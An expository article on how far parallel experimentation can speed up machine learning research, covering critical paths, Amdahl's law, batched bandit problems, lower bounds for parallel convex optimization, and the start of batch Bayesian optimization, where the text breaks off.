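# Parallel versus sequential experimentation and the critical path of machine learning research

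## Why some experiments must wait for others

In machine learning, programs called models get better at a task by adjusting their internal numbers using examples, a process called training. Theory gives only partial guidance on how to build a good model, so researchers learn much of this by trial. They train a model with certain settings, measure its error, change something and train again. Each trial, together with its result, is an experiment. A research programme is a set of experiments, and the steps that connect them, aimed at a goal such as a model that makes fewer mistakes with the same amount of computation.

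A laboratory with enough machines can run many experiments at the same time. A round is a set of experiments that researchers choose before they know any of the results, and the batch size is the number of experiments in the round. (In model training, "batch size" instead means the number of examples a model uses for each update of its parameters.) A plan is adaptive if researchers use earlier results to choose later experiments.

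If the laboratory now buys ten times as many machines, it can run ten times as many experiments in a week. Its research will not necessarily go ten times faster, because some experiments cannot start, or cannot sensibly start, until others have finished. The speedup depends on how much of the programme has to wait, and why.

### Work, critical path and slack

The standard way to show which steps of a research programme must wait for others is a graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second cannot begin until the first ends. In the small invented programme below, each step occupies one machine.

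| Step | Days | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the training data | 3 | nothing |
| Train a small baseline model | 4 | the data |
| Train four variants of the baseline | 5 each | the baseline |
| Train a large model with the best variant's settings | 10 | all four variants |
| Run older models through the final test, for comparison | 6 | nothing |
| Run the large model through the final test | 2 | the large model and the comparison |

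The work, W, is the total time all the steps would take one after another, which is 3 + 4 + 20 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 45 days. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. It runs from the data through the baseline, a variant and the large model to the final test, and its length, C, is 3 + 4 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 24 days. The programme cannot finish faster than this, however many machines are available. A step's slack is how long it can be delayed without delaying the end of the programme. The comparison with older models is not on the critical path. It could end on day 6 and nobody needs it before day 22, so it has 16 days of slack.

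P machines can complete at most P days of work per day, so the programme takes at least W/P days. It also takes at least C days, so the lower bound is the larger of W/P and C. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) gives an upper bound of W/P + C days for any "greedy" schedule, meaning one in which no machine stands idle while a step is ready to run. This upper bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

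Lecture slides from MIT give a short proof that divides the running time of a greedy schedule into two parts. The time when all P machines are busy can total at most W/P, since otherwise the machines would do more work than there is. The rest of the time, at least one machine is idle, and because the schedule is greedy, every step that can run is already running. The longest remaining chain is therefore getting shorter, so this time can total at most C.

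In the invented programme, one machine needs 45 days. Two machines need 29, because the four variants take two shifts. A third machine saves no time, since the variants still take two shifts. A fourth cuts the total to 24 days, and a fifth would never help. Graham (1966) showed in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* that adding processors can even lengthen the time needed for a fixed set of tasks. This can happen when a newly free machine starts a minor task and is still busy when an urgent one comes up.

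A simpler and more famous version of the limit comes from Gene Amdahl of IBM, who in 1967 was defending the single fast computer against proposals to link many slower ones. As Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, observed, about 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on housekeeping, the moving and managing of data, and this part seemed to be sequential by nature. Designers might halve it but would hardly cut it to a third. So even if everything else took no time at all, throughput could rise only five to seven times. The paper has no formula, but the argument is now usually written as one. If a fraction s of the work is strictly serial and N machines can share the rest evenly, then

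speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which approaches 1/s as N grows. A programme that is one-tenth serial runs 9.2 times faster on 100 machines, and can never run more than ten times faster.

The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but researchers with more machines usually do more work. If the team above trains 40 variants instead of four, the work rises from 45 days to 225 while the critical path stays at 24. With 40 machines, the team can therefore do five times the work in the same 24 days. The graph does not show whether the team would learn much more from 40 variants than from four.

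The term "critical path" comes from the planning of large engineering projects. According to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), the chemical company DuPont asked Morgan Walker in December 1956 to look into scheduling, and Walker soon brought in James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. They called the longest chain of jobs the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from the team building PERT, a similar system for the US Navy's Polaris missile programme.

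In the early trials of critical-path scheduling, surprisingly few jobs affected the finishing date. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described the planning of a $10 million chemical plant where only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of the 156 deliveries and design items that the builders had to wait for, seven were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had missed three of those. Better analysis shortened the schedule by two months at no extra cost, and speeding up only the critical jobs could save another two months for 1% more in variable direct cost. At a DuPont works in Louisville, critical-path scheduling cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93.

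The method is harder to apply to research. It assumes that there are enough people and equipment for any schedule it produces, but in one case that Kelley and Walker report, the schedule required 27 mechanics when there were eight. It also needs the list of jobs and their durations in advance. Kelley and Walker wanted to treat applied research, where durations are uncertain, but they could not find a satisfactory measure of how critical a job is under that uncertainty. A more basic difficulty in a research programme is that the steps in the graph depend on the results.

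### Three reasons for waiting

An arrow in the graph can stand for quite different things, and the ways around it differ too.

The result of one experiment often determines which to run next. If a model fails mainly on long documents, the next experiments will be about long documents. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, use this dependence to distinguish sequential from parallel testing. Tests are in series if they use what was learned from earlier tests, and in parallel if they follow a plan fixed in advance. A laboratory can avoid this kind of waiting by running the follow-up to every possible result at once and discarding most of them, but the number of experiments grows quickly. Suppose there are three decisions with ten options each, and the best option at each stage depends on the earlier choices. Making the decisions in turn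 takes 30 experiments in three rounds, while testing every combination in a single round takes 1,000.

In other cases, a step needs something that an earlier step produces, and guessing cannot replace it. Researchers cannot adapt a trained model to medical questions before that model exists, for example. They can sometimes practise on a smaller or older model, but what they learn may not carry over.

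A single experiment may be a long chain of computation. A model learns through a series of updates, each of which starts from the result of the previous one. Running other experiments at the same time doesn't make this one finish sooner. Researchers can shorten it by using faster machines, making fewer updates, or splitting the computation within each update across more processors, though splitting helps only up to a point.

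When someone proposes to speed up research with more machines, it helps to know what the experiments on the critical path are waiting for. If they are waiting for a result, researchers can prepare for several possible results by running extra experiments in parallel, but extra experiments can't replace a missing model or the intermediate steps of a training run.

### One hundred experiments, arranged four ways

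A simplified example can show how much a laboratory loses by not waiting for results. The laboratory can run 100 experiments, each of which tests one change to the current best model. The benefit of each change is drawn at random from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of the changes do harm. The measurements have no error.

Suppose first that the changes in a round exclude one another, as 100 rival designs for the same component would. The laboratory can adopt only the best of them. Running N independent attempts and keeping the best one goes by the name of best-of-N, and its expected result is the expected maximum of N normal draws:

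E[max] = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

φ is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integrand describes one draw landing at x while the other N − 1 fall below it, and the factor N accounts for the fact that any of the draws could be the highest. For N = 100 the integral is 2.51, so one round of 100 gains about 2.5.

The maximum grows very slowly, and a short argument shows why. Call the maximum M. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is no larger than the sum of e^(tX) over all N draws X, and the average of that sum is N·e^(t²/2). Since e^(t·E[M]) is in turn no larger than the average of e^(tM), taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), and so

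E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N).

For 100 draws the bound is 3.03, above the true value of 2.51, but it grows at the right rate for large N. The exact values are 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in experiments adds less than the one before.

If the laboratory splits its experiments into ten rounds of ten, adopting the best change from each round and testing the next ten on top of it, each round gains 1.54 on average, for a total of 15.4. The most sequential option is a hundred rounds of one, in which the laboratory keeps a change only if it helps. Half of the changes help, and those gain √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 on average, so the average gain is 0.399 per round and 39.9 in total. The table shows the results for the splits in between, assuming throughout that the laboratory adopts nothing if every change in a round does harm.

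| Rounds × batch size | Expected gain per round | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 2.51 | 2.5 |
| 2 × 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 5 × 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 20 × 5 | 1.17 | 23.4 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.68 | 34.1 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.40 | 39.9 |

A single round would need more than 10^51 experiments to match ten rounds of ten, because √(2 ln N) would have to reach 15.4.

Changes are separable if their benefits do not depend on one another. For example, one might clean up the training data, another speed up the arithmetic, and a third alter how the model reads its input. If all 100 changes are separable, the laboratory can test them at once and adopt every one that helps. About 50 do, adding 0.80 each, so the total gain is again 39.9, but it takes only one round.

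Real programmes fall somewhere in between. If the 100 changes belong to ten components, with ten rival designs for each, one round yields ten winners worth 1.54 each, or 15.4 in total, as much as ten rounds of ten in sequence. The gain from a round depends on how many independent decisions it can settle. Loch and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Herbert Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would have to try half of the 100^10 possibilities on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Ten people working on one dial each would finish within 100 turns.

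The example omits several complications, and these omissions do not all bias the results in the same direction. Leaving out noise matters least. If measurement error is as large as the spread of the benefits, the laboratory often picks the wrong winner, but each of the four gains falls by about the same factor, √2, to roughly 1.8, 10.9, 28.2 and 28.2, so their ranking does not change.

Running out of ideas reduces the advantage of sequential experiments even more. The example assumes that the laboratory has a new and equally promising set of changes to try after every success. If each adopted change instead shrinks the spread of the remaining benefits by a tenth, ten rounds of ten experiments gain 10.0, while a hundred rounds of one gain only 7.9, because that plan uses up its prospects on small improvements. Moderate batches are then better than running experiments one at a time, even when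 time doesn't matter.

The table also leaves out time and the number of machines. If an experiment takes a day, the plans in the table last anywhere from one day to a hundred. A laboratory with ten machines needs ten days to run 100 experiments, so it loses no time by looking at the results each evening. A laboratory with 100 machines could run ten rounds of 100 in the same ten days. It would gain 25.1, compared with 15.4 for the smaller laboratory, which is 1.6 times the progress for ten times the computing. Large rounds also tend to run late, because a round ends only when its slowest experiment does, and the formula for the maximum applies to delays as well. If experiments take five days on average, with a standard deviation of one day, a round of 100 takes about seven and a half days.

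### What time is worth

Economists studied the same trade-off in terms of cost. Richard Nelson worked on it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, when critics saw rival development projects as wasteful duplication. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of a programme, especially when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He developed the argument in a better-known 1961 paper, where he observed that parallel paths were already "standard practice" in several outstanding industrial laboratories (quoted in Ellerman, 2003, *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*).

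Nelson's most striking example was the atomic bomb project. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that the US authorities at first backed five ways of producing the fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities had cancelled its plant by November 1942. A programme that had funded only the experts' first choice might well have lost years.

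Scherer retells Nelson's numerical example of a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test flights have a 0.4 probability of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and making it work takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built at once, it is $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an expected $12 million by lowering the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%. A third saves more time but raises the expected cost, and is worth building if a month's delay costs $1 million.

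Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype and starting another only if the first was poor. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes this way, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with building two prototypes at once, this saves $7.6 million but takes about 15 months longer, so it is better only if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about half a million dollars.

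Loch and colleagues generalise this: the best mix of parallel and sequential testing depends on the cost of a test relative to the cost of waiting for its result. Expensive tests are better run one after another, and slow tests in large batches. When automated chemistry made it cheap to produce and test a compound, drug companies went from perhaps five or ten compounds per round to hundreds or thousands. New technology can also favour sequential testing. Car designers who replaced physical prototypes with simulations got results almost at once, so they could learn from each test before running the next.

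Researchers can usually combine parallel and sequential work, and a little waiting can bring much of the benefit. Scherer modelled a search in which each trial has a 1% chance of success and failures teach nothing, so the only advantage of waiting is the chance to stop early. Splitting the trials into two rounds was still substantially more profitable than running them all at once, while a third and a fourth round added little. Scherer found that the case for working in sequence becomes stronger when failures do teach something.

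## How many rounds of testing a search problem needs

In Scherer's model, splitting a search into two rounds helped a good deal, but further rounds added little. Mathematicians have proved that certain other well-defined search problems need anywhere from a handful of rounds to many thousands, even when each round can include a huge number of experiments.

This research first addressed the number of observations rather than the number of rounds. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, looked for cheaper ways to inspect manufactured goods, and in 1945 he published a test with no fixed sample size. Suppose that a new training method either leaves a model's score unchanged or raises it by half the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and that a team accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. A conventional test needs 44 measurements. With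 Wald's test, the team calculates after each measurement how many times more probable the results so far would be if the method worked than if it did not, and stops when this ratio rises above 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) or falls below 1/19.

Each measurement moves the logarithm of the ratio towards the correct answer by 0.125 on average, and when the test stops the logarithm has moved by an average of about 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65. The test therefore takes about 2.65/0.125 = 21 measurements on average, about half as many as the conventional test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. But the team has to make these measurements one at a time, in about 21 rounds, while a laboratory with 44 machines could run the conventional test in a single round.

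In Wald's test, the results determine only when to stop. In 1952 Herbert Robbins studied a broader problem in which the results also determine what to observe next. A statistician draws from two populations with unknown averages and tries to make the sum of the draws as large as possible. This is now called the bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

### Choosing among fixed options

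In a bandit problem there is a fixed list of options, and each trial of an option gives a random reward. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward that the searcher loses by not using the best option from the start. If the best option has average reward μ\* and the searcher makes T trials, then

regret = T·μ\* − (expected total reward).

With two options, this is the gap between their averages times the expected number of trials spent on the worse one.

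Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied what happens when the searcher sees results only at the end of each round. Clinical trials work this way, because doctors treat patients in groups and may wait months for the outcome. In the policy they analysed, the searcher divides each round's trials equally between two options until one is clearly ahead at the end of a round, then gives that option all the remaining trials. If neither is clearly ahead when the last round begins, the searcher picks the one with the higher average so far, since anything learned in the last round would come too late to use.

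The hard part is choosing the sizes of the rounds. A search might split T = 1,000,000 trials into two rounds, with a gap of at most 1 between the two options and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the first round has t trials and the gap is large, testing the worse option in that round adds regret of order t. If the gap is smaller than about 1/√t, the first round can't reliably detect it, and the searcher may use the worse option for all the remaining trials, which adds regret of up to about T/√t. These two amounts are roughly equal when t = T^(2/3), or 10,000 trials, and the regret is then also about 10,000.

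With more rounds, the searcher can repeat this balance at each step. If the acceptable regret is a, the first round ends after a trials, and each later round ends at a times the square root of the point where the previous one ended. The rounds therefore end at a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on, and the M-th ends at a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). Setting this equal to T gives

worst-case regret ≈ T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

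| Rounds | Exponent of T | Regret for a million trials, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| Fully adaptive | 1/2 | 1,000 |

In the three-round plan, the rounds end after about 2,700, 139,000 and 1,000,000 trials. Equal rounds would be much worse, because the first would contain 333,000 trials, half of them on the worse option. If the two options' average rewards differed by 1, that round alone would lose about 167,000 in reward.

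Perchet and colleagues also proved that no policy with M rounds can achieve a smaller exponent in the worst case. The guarantee for their own policy requires 2^M ≤ log(2T)/6, which for two rounds means at least 13 billion trials, so for a million trials the table shows a rate of growth and not a guaranteed regret. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) removes this restriction but adds logarithmic factors to the bound. It obtains the same exponent for any number of rounds from 1 to T and any number K of options, with regret proportional to √K, as long as no gap exceeds √K.

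Gao and colleagues showed that choosing the size of each round based on earlier results hardly helps, because it can lower the worst-case regret by at most a factor of order M², and M is small in the cases of interest. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Gaussian-process methods, which use the results at some settings to predict the results at similar ones.

Each extra round at least halves the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1/2. The number of rounds needed to bring worst-case regret close to the fully adaptive level therefore grows only as log log T, so squaring the number of trials adds just one round. The searcher needs more rounds to also do nearly as well as possible when one option is far better than the rest. In that case, a fully adaptive method has regret that grows only as log T, while using M rounds can multiply the regret by about T^(1/M),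 which is 100 for three rounds and a million trials. Avoiding this increase takes roughly log T rounds, or about 14 for a million trials.

Policies with few rounds also did well in simulations. Perchet and colleagues compared their policy with UCB2, a standard method that updates its choices much more often. With normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, their policy had less regret with five rounds than UCB2 with about 50. For a medical study that measures its outcome after six months, they calculated that their policy would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 rounds, or 28 years.

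A laboratory may care less about rewards along the way than about finding the best option with as few tests as possible. For this version of the problem, Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Learning with limited rounds of adaptivity* (2017) that the number of rounds needed to match the worst-case number of tests of a fully adaptive method, up to a constant factor, is of order log\* n for n options. Log\* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, before the result is 1 or less. It is 5 for a million options and stays at 5 for any longer list that a laboratory could write down. So few rounds are enough because a first round with few tests per option can discard most of the options. That leaves many more tests for each remaining option, so the next round can discard an even larger share.

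Recent work has extended these results to harder versions of the problem. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies options whose value depends on circumstances, as a drug's effect depends on the patient, when the searcher does not know how often the options are nearly tied. About log log T rounds are again enough, and necessary, to avoid a large penalty. *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits* (Lyu and Huang, 2026) replaces the list with a continuous range of options, where similar options have similar rewards. Log log T rounds are still necessary, and the searcher must also carry information from one round to the next. For a million trials and a single adjustable setting, this information must total on the order of 100 bits, leaving out logarithmic factors.

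Bandit problems need few rounds because all the options are known at the start. The first round can include every option, and each trial improves an estimate that stays useful in later rounds. Earlier results change only how many more trials each option should get.

### Locating a threshold

A search needs more rounds when each result changes which tests are most useful next. Suppose a laboratory's training code produced good models a million changes ago and produces bad ones now, and exactly one of those changes caused the problem. Testing any version shows, without error, whether it includes the faulty change.

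The laboratory has to test all 999,999 versions in between to be sure of finding the faulty change in one round. With two rounds, it can first test 999 evenly spaced versions, which divide the history into 1,000 stretches of 1,000 changes. The results show which stretch contains the fault, and 999 more tests locate it. Each round of k tests divides the remaining history into k + 1 parts, so r rounds are enough if (k + 1)^r is at least a million.

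| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Adding machines reduces the number of rounds in this search only logarithmically. The search takes 20 rounds with one machine and two with 999, so about a thousand times the equipment makes it ten times faster. Most of the parallel tests are redundant. If version 500,000 has the fault, every later version has it too, so 999 test results can form only 1,000 different patterns and provide about as much information as ten tests run in sequence.

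The same formula applies to some searches for the low points of a function. Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, considered functions that may have several dips but whose downward curvature has a limit, ρ. The searcher starts at most Δ above the lowest value and wants to get close to a point where the slope is at most ε. On a line, with P queries per round, this takes a number of rounds of order

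1 + log(ρΔ/ε²)/log(P + 1).

The result holds when ε is small compared with both the steepest possible slope, G, and √(ρΔ). If ρΔ/ε² is a million, the second term is 20 with one query per round and 3 with 99 queries per round, as in the table.

The same family of functions is far harder to search in many dimensions, because there is no order that lets one answer rule out everything to one side, as it can on a line. Liu proved that the number of rounds is of order ρG²Δ/ε⁴, whether each round has one query or a number of queries equal to any fixed power of the dimension d. The result requires ε² to be at most a small constant times both G² and ρΔ, Δ to be at most G⁴/(ρε²), and d to be large enough. With G = 1, ε = 0.01 and ρΔ = 100, the ratio ρΔ/ε² is again a million, but the number of rounds is about ten billion instead of 20, ignoring constants.

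### Finding a minimum in many dimensions

The best-studied problem of this kind is minimising a convex function. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. In the standard version, the searcher chooses points in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and learns the function's value and slope at each. The slope never exceeds 1 but may change abruptly. The classic method, gradient descent, repeatedly steps downhill and finds a point whose value is within ε of the minimum after about 1/ε² steps. When ε is at least d^(−1/2), no method that tests one point at a time can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

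In 1994 Arkadi Nemirovski asked whether making many queries at once would help. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) describes his result, which covers searches inside a box rather than a ball, by methods that make no random choices. With K queries per round, such a search needs at least on the order of (d/ln(2Kd))^(1/3) · ln(1/ε) rounds to reach accuracy ε in d dimensions. K appears only inside a logarithm, so squaring the number of queries lowers the bound only slightly.

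*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) rediscovered the construction and proved a similar result for ordinary Euclidean distance that also covers randomized methods. It allowed a polynomial number of queries per round, meaning at most some fixed power of the dimension d. Suppose that the slope is at most G, the region has diameter D, and the number of rounds r grows more slowly than d^(1/3)/log d. Then for any method, there is a function on which the error after r rounds is at least about GD/(2√(r + 1)). This bound falls at the same rate as the error with a single query per round, so halving the error still takes about four times as many rounds.

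The proof rests on a function whose important directions come to light only one at a time. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, describe it as follows. Choose N directions v₁, …, v_N at random, all at right angles to one another, and let

f(x) = max over i of (v_i · x − iγ).

Each term is a tilted plane, and f is the height of the highest plane at x. A query returns that plane's slope, which reveals its direction. To reach a low value of f, the searcher must move against all N directions at once, which brings f down to −1/√N or less.

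A searcher who doesn't know a direction has almost no chance of guessing it. In a million dimensions, a point on the edge of the ball chosen without knowledge of v_i typically has an inner product with v_i of about 0.001, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The best of a million guesses reaches only about 0.005 on average, by the bound √(2 ln N) from the hundred-experiment example. If γ is a suitable multiple of √(log d/d), the next plane in line therefore lies above the other planes whose directions are still unknown at every point queried. Each round can then reveal at most one new direction, starting with v₁ in the first round and v₂ in the second.

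After N − 1 rounds the searcher still doesn't know v_N, so f is almost certainly no lower than −(N + 1)γ at any point the searcher can choose. The remaining error is at least 1/√N − (N + 1)γ. This bound is of order 1/√N as long as N^(3/2) is at most 1/(2γ), which gives the limit of about d^(1/3) rounds.

Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit to about √d rounds by adding a second convex function, which they call a wall. At almost every point farther than about √(N/d) from the centre, the wall is higher than the planes, so a query there reveals almost nothing about the hidden directions. Only queries near the centre can reveal them. Inner products are smaller there, so a smaller γ is enough to keep the later planes out of sight. For Q queries per round, N rounds and a permitted failure probability ρ, their theorem requires

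N · log N · √(C·log d/d) ≤ 1/4, where C = 12 + 4·log_d(Q/ρ).

With probability at least 1 − ρ, every point queried then has an error of at least 1/(4√N). With a million queries per round and a failure probability of 1%, the condition holds for up to about 95 rounds in a billion dimensions, but for only seven rounds in a million dimensions. The theorem compares rates of progress, so parallel queries might still save a constant factor.

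When the searcher needs high accuracy, parallel queries do help. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Jambulapati, Sidford and Tian, 2024) summarises the known results at each level of accuracy. If ε is larger than about d^(−1/4), the 1/ε² rounds of gradient descent are optimal even with a polynomial number of queries per round. Between d^(−1/4) and 1/d, the best parallel methods need about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds, and Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that this is optimal from d^(−1/2) down to at least 1/d. Below 1/d, the best known methods are older ones that take about d rounds. The table gives the numbers for a trillion dimensions, without constants and logarithmic factors.

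| Accuracy ε | Rounds of gradient descent, one query each | Rounds with parallel queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 trillion | 100 million |

In the last two rows, the parallel methods use about as many queries in total as gradient descent. At an accuracy of 0.0001, this is only about 22 queries per round, so a modest number of machines gives almost the full benefit. At an accuracy of 0.01, even a million machines would not improve the rate.

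Diakonikolas and Guzmán showed that functions whose slope changes gradually need fewer rounds than functions with creases, on the order of 1/√ε for ordinary distance. They also showed that parallel queries reduce this number by at most a logarithmic factor when d is large enough compared with 1/ε. *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries* (Nie, Shyam and Bullins, 2026) strengthened the lower bounds for other ways of measuring distance, but a gap remains between those bounds and the best known methods.

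High dimension alone does not force a search to be sequential. *Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling* (Dogariu, 2026) studies drawing random samples from bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions whose curvature stays between fixed limits. With a polynomial number of queries per round, this takes on the order of log d rounds, and no method can do it in fewer. Balkanski and Singer cite a similar case, choosing a set of items when each addition is worth less the larger the set already is. Until 2018, the best parallel methods needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of items to get within a constant factor of the best set. Newer methods need a number proportional only to its logarithm. Nemirovski's function is slow to minimise because a searcher must find one direction before any feasible number of queries can reveal the next.

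### Applying the results to research

The bandit results are the easiest to apply because they include methods that work for every set of options meeting the assumptions. A laboratory with a fixed list of candidates and independent, noisy tests can therefore expect to lose little by working in three to five rounds. But the assumptions exclude many searches. The list must not grow during the search, and the quality of each option must not change. A data-cleaning recipe that helps a small model but harms a large one breaks the second condition.

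The lower bounds for convex functions are weaker evidence about real research, because they show only that every method is slow on some function. Nemirovski constructed his function only to prove this, and real problems may be easier. Balkanski and Singer note that parallel computing already helps when a function is the sum of many parts, because different machines can compute the slopes of different parts at the same time. Training a model usually works this way, though the steps still have to follow one another. Researchers also have information that the theorems leave out, such as a theory or a result from another laboratory, which may suggest the fifth improvement before anyone has found the second.

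Even so, the hidden directions resemble a common pattern in research, where fixing a model's worst fault exposes the next one. Suppose a programme has three parts. The team must choose among 20 data-cleaning recipes, which takes four rounds. It must find the highest of 1,000 settings at which training stays stable, which takes three rounds on nine machines. It must also correct 30 faults, each of which becomes visible only after the previous correction. Ten times as many machines would shorten the second part to two rounds and leave the other two almost unchanged. If the parts are independent, the corrections are the critical path, and the programme takes 30 rounds with either number of machines.

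Diakonikolas and Guzmán point out that the lower bounds no longer apply once the number of queries per round is exponential in the dimension, because the searcher could cover the whole region with a fine grid and pick the best point. For the team, this would mean preparing in advance for every possible series of faults. With ten possible faults at each of the 30 corrections, there are 10^30 such series.

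## Tuning settings in batches with Bayesian optimization

In the simplest bandit problems, a trial of one option gives no information about the others. But when researchers tune a model's hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training starts, the options are usually related. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and a model trained with a learning rate of 0.0011 will probably do about as well as one trained with 0.001.

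Bayesian optimization methods use this similarity to predict, from the results so far, how well untried settings will do, and then use the predictions to pick the next trial. The original methods run one trial at a time, because every result changes the predictions. A laboratory with eight machines would rather run eight trials at once, and much of the research since about 2010 has studied how much this worsens the choice of trials.

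### Predicting the results of untried settings

Most of these methods describe the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any trials, the score at each setting is a normal random variable. A formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the scores at two settings, which is high if the settings are similar. After some trials with scores y, the predicted score at a setting x and the variance of that prediction are

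μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) lists the covariances between x and the settings already tried, K holds the covariances among those settings, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores so far. The scores don't appear in the second formula, so the uncertainty depends only on which settings were tried.

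A common rule for picking the next trial is the upper confidence bound. It selects the setting with the highest value of μ(x) + √β·√v(x), the predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The rule can therefore pick a setting because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is uncertain.

In an invented example, a laboratory with four machines has time for two rounds of four trials to choose among 33 learning rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.1. Higher scores are better, the measurements have no noise, and before any trials each score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between the scores of two learning rates halves for every tenfold difference between the rates. The laboratory has no results yet, so it spreads the first four trials out, at about 0.00003, 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. The scores are −1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

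A learning rate of 0.001 lies halfway between the second and third of these. Its correlation with each is 0.71, and their correlation with each other is 0.5, so the formula gives each a weight of 0.71/1.5 = 0.47. With this kernel, the two results farther away get no weight. The predicted score is 0.47 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.47. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.47 × 0.71 = 0.33, so the standard deviation is 0.58. If √β is 2, the upper confidence bound is 1.63, the highest of the 33. The table shows some of the others.

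| Learning rate | Prediction | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Upper bound once 0.001 is pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.0013 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 1.22 |
| 0.0018 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| 0.0075 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

### Choosing four trials at once

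With one machine, the laboratory would now try a learning rate of 0.001 and update its predictions, but with four it has to pick three more settings before it knows that result. Applying the same rule again would pick 0.001 again. Picking the four settings with the highest bounds is hardly better, because these are neighbouring learning rates, from 0.00075 to 0.0018.

Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2014), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, solved this by treating pending results as if they were already known. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *On Batch Bayesian Optimization*, write out the step for a single pending trial at a setting z. If c(x, z) is the current covariance between the scores at x and z, a result y changes the model as follows:

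new μ(x) = μ(x) + c(x, z)·(y − μ(z)) / (σ² + v(z))

new v(x) = v(x) − c(x, z)² / (σ² + v(z)).

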